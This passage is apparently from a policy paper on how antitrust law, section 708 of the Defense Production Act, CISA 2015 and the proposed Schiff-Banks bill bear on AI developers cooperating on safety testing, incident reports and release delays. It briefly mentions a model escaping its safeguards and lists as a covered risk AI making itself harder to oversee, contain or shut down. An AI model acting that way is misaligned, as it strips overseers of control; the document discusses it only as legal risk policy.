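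An AI sponsor could collect reports of safety incidents in the same way, but it would find it harder to hide their source. Adding a glove maker's output to a national total hides that company's figure. A report on how one of four frontier models escaped its safeguards is useful because of its technical detail, and the other three developers might use that detail to work out whose model it was.

### Antitrust officials in the room

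A FEMA official chaired each sub-committee. The first plan provided for five, one to define what equipment the country needed and the others for respirators, gloves, gowns, and eye and face coverings. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could attend any meeting and review any proposed action, including data transfers. If they thought a proposal went beyond the antitrust protection, they had to warn the sub-committee as soon as they noticed. FEMA could also ask the Justice Department whether a particular step was legal. The Attorney General could remove a company from the plan.

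Both antitrust agencies sent delegates, according to a meeting notice in the Federal Register (2022). At a similar meeting for AI developers, a lawyer who is unsure whether testers may discuss a rival's training methods could ask an agency official. Developers can file under the NCRPA, but they cannot get advice that way.

The public had limited access to the meetings. FEMA opened the first hour of the October meeting to anyone who logged in, up to 450 people, and reserved the second hour for companies that had signed the agreement (FEMA 2020). The protective equipment group met by web conference for 90 minutes on December 21, and FEMA published the notice ten days later (FEMA 2020), which the plan allowed for closed meetings. In 2022 FEMA closed two meetings on drugs and medical devices because members might have to reveal trade secrets. It also said that open meetings could drive companies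 away, and that the agreement depended entirely on their willingness to take part. If an AI sponsor closed its meetings for the same reasons, outsiders would have to trust the antitrust officials to notice collusion.

FEMA also kept the power to decide which hospitals or regions needed masks most. Members could only advise the chair, and the first plan limited the antitrust defense to actions taken under FEMA's direction and active supervision. A consortium that copied these terms could not really veto a release itself. Its members could recommend holding a model back, but a federal official would decide whether to ask the developer to do so. Some developers would welcome that because the official would take much of the blame. Others may want an industry body so that the government stays out of their release decisions.

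Supervision of this kind suits occasional meetings. FEMA planned quarterly public meetings, and the sub-committees that defined requirements for drugs and devices were also scheduled to meet quarterly. Safety researchers who wanted to exchange information several times a week would need an official available just as often, or would have to send everything through the sponsor and wait.

### Did the pandemic agreement work?

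FEMA officials and participating industry representatives told GAO that the voluntary agreement was well-intended but came too late to have a meaningful impact and duplicated other efforts. These are opinions, but FEMA's is more believable because the agency had reason to speak well of its own program. GAO counted over 2.5 million priority ratings on contracts and orders and 222 investments worth about $3.2 billion under other parts of the Act, but it gave no such figure for the voluntary agreement. Readers therefore cannot tell from the review whether the agreement got hospitals any extra masks. GAO also did not assess the agreement's effect on competition.

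The complaint about duplication is plausible. Before the agreement took effect, FEMA was already working with industry through a Supply Chain Task Force, and a senior official, David Bibo, said the agreement would take that collaboration "to the next level". The government also had faster tools. In April 2020, while FEMA was beginning to set up the agreement, the Department of Health and Human Services used a compulsory order to make two companies sell it a shipment of imported face masks.

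Later documents suggest that the work never made much progress. When FEMA convened the drug and device groups in March 2022, ten months after completing their plans, the stated aims still included identifying "potential Objectives and Actions". The transport plan did worse. FEMA completed it in October 2021 and published it the following February in *Plan of Action To Establish a National Strategy* (2022). It held a meeting on March 2 and then canceled the next six. FEMA's *Meetings To Implement Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement* (2022) explains that transport had improved somewhat and that other efforts were dealing with the plan's draft recommendations. This notice appeared in May, after five of the six dates had passed.

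The agreement's five-year term ended on August 17, 2025. The Attorney General could have approved an extension, but FEMA does not appear to have announced one.

Section 708 may still be a useful model for AI. The agreement mainly dealt with a shortage, which the government could also address with purchases, subsidies and compulsory orders. The government has fewer substitutes for cooperation among AI developers who want to test one another's unreleased models. But the agreement came too late even though FEMA had a declared emergency, willing companies and existing rules.

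### The sealift and tanker agreements

The Transportation Department's two agreements have lasted much longer. Officials set them up in the 1980s and 1990s and have renewed them every five years. One gives the armed forces access to commercial cargo ships and related transport equipment if the country mobilizes for a major war, and the other covers tankers that can supply fuel. Transportation officials told GAO that the agreements were useful because they regularly brought the industry, the Defense Department and their own department together to plan. This is also the view of the officials who run the agreements, and GAO did not measure how much faster the ships would sail as a result.

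The shipping model differs from the pandemic agreement mostly in timing. Shipowners and officials can work out their roles years before a war, while FEMA was recruiting companies during the emergency. An AI agreement would do better to follow the shipping model, with developers and officials regularly rehearsing a response to a dangerous test result.

Planning would be harder for AI developers, though. The military can estimate years ahead how many tankers it would need, but developers may not know what a new model can do until they test it. A plan written around one danger, such as help with biological weapons, might not cover the next one that emerges.

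### The munitions finding of June 2026

On June 11, 2026, President Trump took the first step toward another set of agreements with a memorandum to the Secretary of War, the administration's current title for the defense secretary. The Federal Register (2026) published it six days later. In nearly the exact words of section 708, the memorandum finds that current conditions may pose a "direct threat" to national defense or to preparations for it. It supports this finding with one sentence, which cites limited production capacity, fragile supply chains, parts with long lead times and related bottlenecks in making munitions. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post lists solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems among the scarcest components.

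Administration officials described the finding as a way to bring defense companies together, for example to speed up missile production, even where antitrust law might otherwise prevent it, according to The Washington Times (2026). Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, called it "a way for us to communicate and leverage industry" at a think-tank event that ExecutiveGov covered. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) found it less clear what the finding would add, since the administration was already dealing with contractors such as Lockheed Martin. At about the same time, the Pentagon helped Lockheed Martin and GM Defense begin working together to apply car-factory methods to munitions. That project is not a section 708 agreement, and Großwald's *Trump Invokes the Defense Production Act for Solid Rocket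 Motors and Guidance* presents it as a parallel effort.

The finding names no companies and sets no deadline, and the secretary must still follow the usual rules on consultation and approval. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since concluded any agreement under the finding. If the Pentagon moved at FEMA's pace, counting from the president's delegation of authority in each case, it would have had an approved agreement at the start of November 2026 and would publish its first plan in late February 2027.

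For AI, the memorandum is most useful as an example of what a president has to write. A finding that frontier models may be able to disable power grids could be just as short. Its drafters would still have to address the narrower reading of the Act in *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center policy brief (Mehra 2025). Mehra argues that presidents have properly used the Act for tangible crises of supply and production, a description that fits rocket motors much better than software. He accepts, however, that manufacturers can use voluntary agreements to plan for future crises.

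### Dependence on a willing administration

A president can make the finding in a page, but companies have no way to obtain it if the president does not want an agreement. They also cannot count on the departments to ask for it. The other five departments GAO reviewed said they had other ways to coordinate with industry or were still considering how best to use voluntary agreements.

An administration can also stop using an agreement without formally ending it. A new sponsor with no interest in AI safety could stop scheduling meetings, and members may not hold them on their own. FEMA probably had sound reasons for canceling the transport meetings, but the members had no say in the decision.

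AI policy has already changed sharply between presidents. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of powerful models. Mehra criticized the order as going beyond the statute, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A consortium that depended on section 708 could lose its government sponsor just as abruptly, and its members would then have to stop their joint work or continue without the antitrust defense.

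### Agreements to supply more, and agreements to hold back

All the agreements that GAO reviewed are meant to get more goods or ships to where the government needs them, and so is the munitions finding. Officials have no recent experience supervising companies that agree to sell less. The credit restraint program of 1951 did limit lending, but it ran under the old exemption, long before Congress required active supervision and a finding on less restrictive alternatives.

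FEMA's emergency powers came closest. In exigent circumstances, its first plan allowed members to "deconflict" overlapping demands from their customers, which could mean deciding which supplier would serve which hospital. Without an antitrust defense, such an agreement could look like an illegal division of the market. The antitrust agencies were evidently prepared to supervise it. But allocating scarce masks doesn't reduce their supply, so this example would be of little help to the Attorney General in deciding whether 60 days was too long to keep a new AI model off the market.

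Developers in a coordinated delay would also have a stronger incentive to leave than mask distributors had in 2020. A distributor could sell all its stock whether or not it cooperated, so membership cost it little. A developer would lose sales every week of the delay, and the first to leave would gain the most.

The pandemic agreement let a company withdraw on 15 days' notice, "subject to the fulfillment of obligations" it had already taken on. An AI plan could try to use similar wording to hold a developer to a delay already under way, but the developer would point to its right under FEMA's rules to leave. The other members might therefore be able to rely on a delay of no more than 15 days.

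## 2020 to early 2026: the first proposals for AI

Congress wrote none of these statutes for AI, and writers on AI policy took them up gradually. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a long report on how AI developers could let outsiders verify their claims, covers antitrust law only in a short appendix. The appendix cites *Professional Engineers* for the point that courts have consistently rejected safety as a defense. It also warns that joint work could slow progress or make rivals' products more alike. It concludes that competing laboratories can still work together if they have "the right antitrust governance procedures", but it does not describe these procedures or propose any new law.

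### From an appendix to a draft bill

Over the next few years, the proposed agreements became more specific. Alaga and Schuett designed a pausing scheme in 2023 and had to consider whether a contract among developers to stop work would be legal. In a 2024 request for guidance, Anthropic said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards" (quoted in Felstead).

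Section 708 of the Defense Production Act entered the discussion in March 2024, when Nathan Barnard pointed out in *The Defence production act and AI policy* that the Act lets companies make agreements that antitrust law would normally forbid.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) developed the idea that July in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), which surveys the powers the government could use to track and license frontier AI without new legislation. The paper ranks the Defense Production Act first among eleven groups of powers and antitrust enforcement ninth. LawAI suggested that under section 708 developers could share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, pause, or agree on how fast to increase the size of their training runs. Together, these agreements might work as a voluntary substitute for licensing. LawAI still preferred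 a government system, because developers have commercial reasons to refuse or break a voluntary agreement.

Critics of President Biden's 2023 order on AI had objected that the Defense Production Act is about production, not restriction. LawAI defended the order's reporting rules by replying that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding. The same argument would help justify a joint testing program under section 708 of the Act, but it would help less with a pause, because a pause is not a step in production.

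Before the Just Security article appeared, its writers worked on a new statute through another organization, the Law Reform Institute. Felstead quotes the May 30, 2025 draft of this statute, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. Under the draft, companies would not violate antitrust law by exchanging "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" in order to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk. The draft is modeled on CISA 2015, which exempts the sharing of cyber threat information. The draft's exemption would not depend on a government sponsor, as section 708 does, or on a contract, as the NCRPA does, so two researchers at rival companies could exchange such information by telephone.

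The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that would be illegal without the exemption. Developers would therefore risk a court order to stop cooperating, but presumably not damages for their past cooperation.

This wording suits information sharing and joint testing, but a promise not to release a model is harder to describe as "assistance". In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta used nearly the same title for his own proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It has a separate clause on coordinating delays, apparently to avoid relying on the word "assistance" alone.

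### Felstead's paper of November 2025

Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examined the existing statutes more closely than the earlier proposals had. His paper covers seven forms of cooperation between developers: testing each other's models, reporting incidents, exchanging safety methods, pooling computing power, building models for use in safety tests, setting standards and pausing development. He expects most to raise few serious antitrust concerns. The legal risk comes from four kinds of agreement or exchange that could result from safety work.

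| Antitrust concern | Felstead's examples | Could a safety consortium avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting output | Developers pause development when a model fails a test | No, if it wants a coordinated delay |
| Fixing prices | Two developers set a minimum price for their safest models, or agree not to undercut each other, to pay for safety research | Yes, each can set its own prices |
| Dividing markets | One developer serves businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicated work | Yes, though specialization can develop without an explicit agreement |
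| Sharing sensitive information | Researchers exchange release dates or pricing plans along with technical data | Mostly, but access to an unreleased model may itself reveal commercial plans |

Felstead focuses mostly on pauses, which the NCRPA probably does not cover because it excludes restrictions on marketing and distribution. He proposes an exception to that exclusion for pauses triggered by a narrowly defined event, such as the discovery of a new vulnerability or an unexpected dangerous capability. The developers would have to show that the pause was linked to reducing a risk, agree on it through a transparent process, limit its length and leave it open to review.

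Suppose a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon during a test, and four developers then hold back similar models for 60 days under rules they published the year before. Their agreement would have a good chance of meeting these conditions. An open-ended agreement to slow down because AI was advancing too fast would not meet them, since it would have no defined trigger or end date.

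Felstead offers his proposals as starting points for discussion. He does not draft the amendment or specify who would review a pause. The agencies do not approve anything under the NCRPA, so Congress would have to give them the job of reviewing pauses or leave that to a court if someone later sued. A consortium would also struggle to be transparent about a test whose details could help an attacker. A pause in training, as opposed to release, might fall under the NCRPA's separate exclusions for members' other research and production.

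A larger difficulty is that the NCRPA would give a pause little protection even if the act covered it. Felstead himself acknowledged in June 2026 that a court applying the rule of reason might not accept safety as a justification. If the 60-day pause cost customers $200 million, developers who had filed a notice might escape the per se rule but still owe that amount plus interest. To make a pause reasonably secure, Congress would also have to either tell courts to weigh safety or remove liability altogether.

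Felstead prefers an exemption for information sharing and thinks the Law Reform Institute's draft has "considerable merit". He leaves section 708 for future work, along with Australian and European procedures that exempt whole classes of agreements. He considers legislation the cleanest and most durable solution but doubts that a gridlocked Congress will act soon.

### Does fear of antitrust law explain the lack of cooperation?

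All these proposals assume that antitrust law deters developers from cooperating. LawAI stated this as a fact in a 2024 memorandum, writing that developers had not cooperated on safety because they feared enforcement. The memorandum's footnote cites only Alaga and Schuett's discussion of whether pausing agreements would be illegal. That discussion gives developers a reason to be afraid, but it isn't evidence of what any developer decided.

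Companies' statements are somewhat better evidence. According to Just Security, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that antitrust concerns hinder cooperation on security risks. Employees of leading developers also often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for not doing more. The public statements show that the companies want clearer rules, but they are weaker evidence of why the companies behave as they do. Any company would like less legal risk, and citing legal concerns looks better than admitting that it would rather not help a rival. The private remarks are closer to the companies' actual decisions, but outsiders cannot check them, and the people reporting them support the Schiff-Banks bill.

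The explanation is still believable, because a company lawyer who approves a conversation between rivals gets little credit if it goes well and much of the blame if it leads to a lawsuit. LawAI also pointed out that some of the developers were already involved in very large antitrust cases or expecting them.

The most specific evidence is Chris Meserole's testimony that members of the Frontier Model Forum were cautious even about discussing distillation. American developers all want to prevent distillation, which he testified had helped cut their lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. It is a useful test case because rivalry gives them less reason to hold back than in joint testing, where one company's engineers might expose another's weaknesses.

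Developers would need to exchange information such as signs of suspicious accounts, the networks that requests come from and patterns of behavior, according to a think tank that Just Security cites. Courts would probably judge such an exchange under the rule of reason. If members hesitated even to discuss detection, their lawyers' caution apparently went well beyond what the law clearly forbids. But Meserole speaks for companies that would profit from joint action against copying. Account data can also reveal a developer's customers, so members may have hesitated partly to protect commercial secrets.

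The joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to interpret, because either trade secrecy or the antitrust fear that Felstead suspects could explain why the companies chose released models. It also shows that two fierce rivals could run their internal tests on each other's models without a safe harbor, which is evidence against the strongest claims that antitrust law deters such cooperation.

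Developers also appear not to have used the NCRPA's limit on damages to protect joint testing. If treble damages were the main obstacle, at least one group of leading developers might have been expected to file for a joint testing program. The Just Security article's reply that researchers need to cooperate quickly and informally is convincing for an urgent warning, but less so for a test that two companies spend months preparing. The article also accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

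Fear of antitrust liability probably discourages developers from exchanging information about distillation and from discussing joint delays to releases. There is much less evidence that it discourages joint testing of unreleased models, where the desire for secrecy alone could explain what developers have done. A safe harbor would reduce the antitrust risk of such testing, but a company that did not want a rival to see its next model would still refuse.

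### The guidelines of 2000

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could give developers some reassurance without waiting for Congress. In 2000 they published the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, partly because they recognized that the mere perception of hostile antitrust laws might deter useful joint work. Under the guidelines, the agencies would apply the rule of reason even to a type of agreement that might otherwise be illegal per se, if the restriction was reasonably related to a genuine joint project and reasonably necessary to achieve its benefits. Developers could have cited this passage to defend a short wait for test results, but not a general slowdown.

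The guidelines also created "safety zones", in which the agencies would presume that a collaboration was lawful. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts elsewhere could serve as close substitutes. Felstead concedes that probably neither would help frontier developers. To fit in the first zone, four members could average no more than 5 percent of the market each. A consortium that included nearly every leading developer might leave fewer than the three comparable outside efforts that the second zone required. Adding developers would make a consortium more useful for safety but less likely to fit in a safety zone.

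The agencies long had another safe harbor for exchanges of information, and ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) lists its conditions. A third party had to manage the exchange, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each statistic, none could account for more than a quarter of it, and it had to be impossible to work out a single company's figures. These conditions suit surveys of wages or prices, but not warnings that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards. Such a warning is of little use after three months and would lose its meaning if averaged with four others.

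### The withdrawal and the inquiry of 2026

In December 2024, the agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. They said the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment*. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission and later its chairman, dissented. On February 23, 2026, the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. In the FTC's announcement, Ferguson says the earlier administration acted "entirely out of spite and resentment" and left millions of businesses without guidance.

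The announcement invites comment on which new technologies and business models need guidance, and gives algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labor collaborations as examples. It does not mention AI safety, but several respondents did. Just Security lists RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Mercatus Center's Alden Abbott and the Law Reform Institute among those who asked for guidance on AI security risks. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wrote specifically to request "clear antitrust safe harbors" for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

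The investment firm a16z (2026) was more concerned about startups. It argued that the withdrawal had exposed ordinary projects, such as comparing AI models' performance, to a costly and uncertain analysis that large companies could afford more easily. Its example is less persuasive than its general point, because MLCommons makes such comparisons and has protected itself by filing under the NCRPA.

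Other comments would help a frontier consortium less. The International Center for Law & Economics asked the agencies to restore the 20 percent safety zone and add one of 25 percent for research and development. Four developers would fit within the 25 percent zone only if their market shares averaged 6.25 percent or less. The state attorneys general opposed exceptions for particular industries, so they would presumably object to a special rule for AI whatever the percentage.

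The agencies were still revising the guidelines on July 1, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the new version should contain. In August, Just Security noted that no guidance on AI security risks had appeared. The experts the Chamber consulted in November were still hoping for such guidance, and the agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines by early December 2026.

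Ferguson supports new guidelines, but he may not favor AI developers. In September he questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

### Business review letters

A consortium can use the Justice Department's business review procedure without waiting for general guidelines. Companies describe what they propose to do and ask how the department would respond. Felstead lists the three usual answers: the department does not presently intend to sue, it declines to state its intentions, or it will sue if the companies go ahead. The Federal Trade Commission has a similar procedure for advisory opinions.

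Even a favorable letter states only the department's present intention. In *United States v. Grinnell*, a federal court refused to treat such a statement as future immunity. The letter also covers only the conduct the companies described, so a consortium that added a release veto to its testing program would need to request another letter.

In November 2025, Felstead wrote that no frontier developer had yet made a request, though he knew of no legal barrier to one. He suggests developers may fear that the department would decline to answer, leaving them with more uncertainty and perhaps an investigation. That fear is reasonable if the request concerns a coordinated delay. If the department officially stated that it would sue over the delay, private plaintiffs could also use that statement.

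Business review letters often take months, which makes them useless for urgent warnings, as Just Security observes. They work better for joint testing, because a consortium that wanted to test its members' models every year could describe the program once and begin after it had the answer. One of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the letters well suited to AI safety cooperation, and another asked the agencies to answer requests for them promptly.

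### Who can ignore federal guidance

Guidelines and letters cover only federal enforcement, so they cannot stop a private plaintiff or a state attorney general from suing. New guidelines would not have prevented subscribers from suing four developers in September 2026. The agencies also cannot abolish treble damages or tell judges to disregard *Professional Engineers*. A court might find the agencies' analysis persuasive, but it would follow the Supreme Court if the two conflicted.

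The federal agencies don't always agree either. After the Federal Trade Commission won an injunction against the chipmaker Qualcomm, the Justice Department supported Qualcomm on appeal and argued that the order would harm national security. According to LawAI, the appeals court cited that concern when it put the injunction on hold. A consortium with a favorable letter from the Justice Department would still want to know the Commission's view.

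Supporters of guidance reply that a mistaken statute could do more damage than mistaken guidance. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November warned that Congress might write rules that reflected short-term politics or soon became obsolete as technology changed. Guidance carries similar risks, but agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily. This argument is serious because AI changes so fast. A law based on the dangers that worried people in 2020 might well have left out distillation, and Congress took 22 years to respond to *Hydrolevel*.

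Agencies can act faster than that, but more than nine months after the inquiry opened, they had issued no new guidelines. Guidelines are also easy to withdraw, which is a drawback for anyone relying on them. If a consortium had designed its rules around the guidelines in November 2024, the guidelines would have been gone a month later. A consortium that only shared incident reports could probably have carried on, because courts would still have applied the rule of reason. But private plaintiffs could have sued members for agreeing to delay their models, even while the guidelines were in force.

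## 2015 to 2026: the cybersecurity exemption and the AI bill built on it

Companies that wanted to warn one another about hackers once had the same complaint about antitrust law that AI developers have now. Federal agencies issued guidance for them in 2014, and Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). The main AI exemption before Congress, the Schiff-Banks bill, is modeled on that law. The bill adapts the law's protection for sharing information and adds a protection the 2015 law lacks, for agreements to delay AI models.

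### The policy statement of 2014

A bank hit by a cyberattack often learns information that would help other banks, such as the address of the attacking computer. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission found that some companies hesitated to share such information with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. That April, according to Just Security, the agencies said antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that this information is mostly technical and reveals little about prices or business plans.

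The statement could not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing, and many companies still wanted a law. Congress passed CISA 2015 in December of that year, 20 months after the statement. Just Security accepts that the law may not have greatly changed what companies could lawfully do. Its main benefit was that a cautious company lawyer could now point to a statute.

### What CISA 2015 protects and excludes

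Under CISA 2015, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures", or help one another prevent, investigate or limit an attack. An indicator might be a sample of malicious code, and a defensive measure might be a filter that blocks it. The companies must act for a cybersecurity purpose, but they don't need a contract, notice or government sponsor, so an engineer can telephone a rival during an attack.

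Under Section 108(e), the law does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of information about prices, costs, customer lists and future competitive plans. The limits on sharing customer lists and competitive plans would cause trouble for AI developers. A developer that warns its rivals about suspicious accounts may reveal who its customers are, and developers cannot coordinate a delay without discussing their release plans.

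CISA 2015 already covers some threats to AI companies. If hackers break into a developer's network to steal a model, the law lets the developer warn its competitors. But the law deals with threats to computer systems and the data on them, so it does not cover the discovery that a model gives good advice on making a biological virus.

Distillation is harder to classify because the copier may only open accounts and ask the model millions of questions, and the law's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that Congress should still add definitions for things like distillation attacks.

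### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress enacted CISA 2015 for ten years, and it expired at the end of September 2025. Since then Congress has renewed it for a few months at a time, usually in stopgap spending bills. It had lapsed twice by late November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension runs to December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The temporary parts of the Defense Production Act expire the same day. Congress does not appear to have extended CISA 2015 again by early December.

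Few people in Washington oppose the law. The Trump administration's cyber officials want a simple renewal, and the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend it through 2035. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, who will support a long renewal only if Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the law with a federal agency that has the same initials.

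Business groups hope to get around Paul by putting a ten-year renewal in the annual defense policy bill. Thirty-five of them asked Congress for this in a letter, according to Starks (2026), *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The House version contains a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not.

CISA 2015 still protects information that companies shared while it was in force, but not information they share during a lapse. During the first lapse, Peters introduced a bill that would have covered the gap retroactively. An AI consortium under a similar law would need to check whether the protection was in force before sending each urgent warning.

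So far the uncertainty seems to have done limited damage. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in companies' sharing, though the law's status may have discouraged new organizations from starting. His impression is informal, but it fits the view that CISA 2015's main effect was to reassure people. Companies that have exchanged warnings for ten years have established practices and can continue through a short gap. AI developers have less experience with sharing, so an uncertain exemption would probably deter them more.

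### The six risks in the Schiff-Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff (D-CA) and Jim Banks (R-IN) introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on July 23, 2026. Representatives Bob Latta (R-OH) and George Whitesides (D-CA) sponsored it in the House. The Senate text defines six risks that developers may work on together.

| Covered risk | Limiting condition |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distills, weaponizes, trains, develops or deploys AI | It poses a significant threat to national security |
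| AI helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | The help is substantial |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure or causes operators to lose control of it | A significant effect on security or on public health or safety is reasonably likely |
| AI makes itself harder to oversee, contain or shut down | The reduction is substantial, and the person who loses control had authority or responsibility for it |
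| AI improves itself or other AI autonomously | This creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above |
| AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access | The access creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above, or benefits one of the four countries |

The sponsors promote the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage, but every listed risk except the first could arise entirely inside an American laboratory. The list also names loss of control over AI, so developers would not have to argue, as they would under section 708, that an escaping model threatens national defense.

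The list of harms omits many familiar complaints about AI, including fraud, bad medical advice, job losses and harm to children. Copying by an American rival would qualify only if it created a substantial risk of one of the listed harms.

The definition of a covered risk is loose within its six subjects. It requires only the "potential" for AI to do one of these things, with no minimum probability and no requirement that anyone has seen a warning sign. Almost any frontier model has some potential to help with a cyberattack, so a developer could usually name a covered risk, but it would have more trouble showing that it acted only because of that risk.

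### Sharing information and assistance

The bill's first protection covers companies that exchange "information or assistance" about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel. The permitted purposes include evaluating and testing, so one developer could lend another its testers or computers, or give it access to an unreleased model. Like CISA 2015, the bill requires no contract or notice for these exchanges. It would therefore protect a phone call between two researchers, which the NCRPA probably does not cover.

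The protection is open to any "non-Federal entity", which CISA 2015 defines to include private companies and state and local governments. A startup, a university or an outside testing laboratory could use it without joining a consortium.

To be protected, a company that receives information must also use it for a security purpose and already have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. The bill does not define "reasonable." A large developer might keep the information inside a separate safety team and record who opens it, but a ten-person startup may not have a separate team. Just Security argues that the bill would help smaller developers as well as large ones. That is true of a startup that sets up controls in advance, but one without them might have no protection if it receives an urgent warning from a competitor.

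The bill takes the wording of its list of forbidden conduct almost entirely from CISA 2015. Its information-sharing clause does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. The bill leaves out the older law's ban on exchanging customer lists and future competitive plans. Omitting customer lists makes the bill more useful against distillation, because developers could compare suspicious accounts. Omitting competitive plans removes an express barrier to discussing release dates, one of the most sensitive subjects for competitors, although developers would still need a security reason to raise them.

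### Agreements to delay

A separate clause covers companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce covered risks by delaying or limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Under *Professional Engineers*, courts refuse to consider the argument that an agreement serves safety. The clause would override that decision for these agreements by making a safety purpose a condition of the exemption.

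Because the Schiff-Banks bill uses the word "agreements", developers could presumably also sign an enforceable contract, with inspections and penalties for anyone who released a model early. FEMA's rules under section 708 let any company leave a voluntary agreement, but the bill contains no such right. However, the bill gives developers no defense if a customer sues over a model that arrives late, while section 708 offers one in an emergency.

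Before the delay begins, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific covered risk and the scope of the restriction. The department does not have to approve the plan, and the companies can start the delay as soon as they have sent the notice.

This speed would help if testers found a serious danger three days before a release, when a process like section 708's would be too slow to be useful. But the department would have to investigate during the delay, and a two-week delay could end before a judge heard the case. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay and does not require anyone to show whether a shorter one, or publishing the test results, would have worked as well.

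The department must keep the notice confidential and may use it only to seek an injunction under the bill. Secrecy makes sense when a notice describes how a model could help an attacker, but the confidentiality also covers the companies' names and the length of the delay, which would rarely help an attacker. By contrast, the government publishes the members' names and a general description of their work under the NCRPA. Under the bill, customers who could not buy a promised model might never learn that its maker had agreed with competitors to hold it back, and would then have little reason to sue.

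The confidentiality clause could cause a problem for the developers too. If a private plaintiff did sue, the developers would need to prove that they had filed a notice, but the bill allows notices to be used only in injunction cases. A court would probably read this restriction as applying only to the government, though adding a few words to the bill could remove the doubt.

### The gap in the ban on boycotts

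The press release *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) describes the bill as explicitly prohibiting price fixing, market allocation, monopolization and boycotts. The prohibition applies only to the clause on sharing information and assistance, and the clause on delays has no equivalent.

The drafters may have had a good reason for this. An agreement not to release a model is a collective refusal to supply customers, so a general ban on boycotts could have removed the protection for delays. But the bill's protection is not limited to agreements about the companies' own models. Three large cloud providers could agree to deny computing power to a startup whose model had failed a safety test, and describe this as limiting the "development" or "training" of dangerous AI. If they had filed a notice and could prove their purpose,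 the startup might lose an antitrust case it would have a good chance of winning today.

The providers' argument might fail, because judges generally interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly and providers that also sold competing models would struggle to prove pure motives. Congress could settle the matter by protecting only agreements in which each company restricts its own models, or the services it provides to them, and by banning joint action against outsiders.

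### Proving an "exclusive purpose"

The strictest condition in the bill is that companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the definition lets an "insubstantial part" of the action serve other purposes. The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it acted in good faith and for the required purpose.

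The AI bill's test is stricter than the one in CISA 2015, which requires a cybersecurity purpose but does not use the word "exclusive" or specify who must prove what. It is also stricter than the test in section 708, which requires the plaintiff to show that a company intended to violate antitrust law.

A competitive company's motives are usually mixed. A developer that joins a 60-day delay may save money on computing, catch up with a rival or gain time to fix an unrelated fault. A company can benefit in these ways even if it joined for safety reasons, but plaintiffs would look for emails in which executives welcomed the benefit. If the company spent 50 of the 60 days repairing a dangerous flaw and the other 10 lining up the release with an advertising campaign, a court might call the 10 days a substantial part. Under the definition, the company could then lose its protection for the whole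 delay, including the 50 days spent on the repair.

Each company must prove its own purpose, so one developer's damaging emails would not automatically expose the others to liability. This is less clear when only two companies are involved, because the bill protects an agreement between "2 or more" entities with the required purpose. If one lacked that purpose, a plaintiff could argue that the other had no protected partner.

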